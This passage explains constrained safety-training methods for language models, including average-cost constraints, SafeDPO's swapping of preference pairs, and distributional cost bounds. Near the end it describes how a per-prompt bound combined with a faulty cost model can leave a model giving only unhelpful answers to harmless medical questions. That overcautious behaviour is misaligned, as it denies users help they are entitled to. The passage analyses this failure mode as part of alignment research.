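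Du and colleagues start from a problem in which every possible answer from the model must have a cost of at most 0. They consider this too hard to solve with neural networks, so they limit the average cost instead. SafeDPO works on individual pairs of answers. If annotators preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one, it swaps the two before training, so the model learns to favour the safe answer. SafeDPO requires training only one model, but it did considerably worse than primal-dual DPO in Du and colleagues' experiments.

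A high-confidence guarantee on the average doesn't solve the problem, because it only makes it more certain that the average meets the limit. Another paper by Chittepu and colleagues, *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, constrains the whole distribution of costs to catch rare but severe failures. This is closer to the tail bounds described earlier.

A bound on every prompt can be met only if each prompt has an acceptable answer, which for a dangerous request may be a refusal. Such a bound also makes errors in the cost model more important. If the cost model wrongly assigns a positive cost to every useful answer to a harmless medical question, low costs on other prompts can offset the error under an average bound, but a bound on each prompt leaves the language model with only unhelpful answers.
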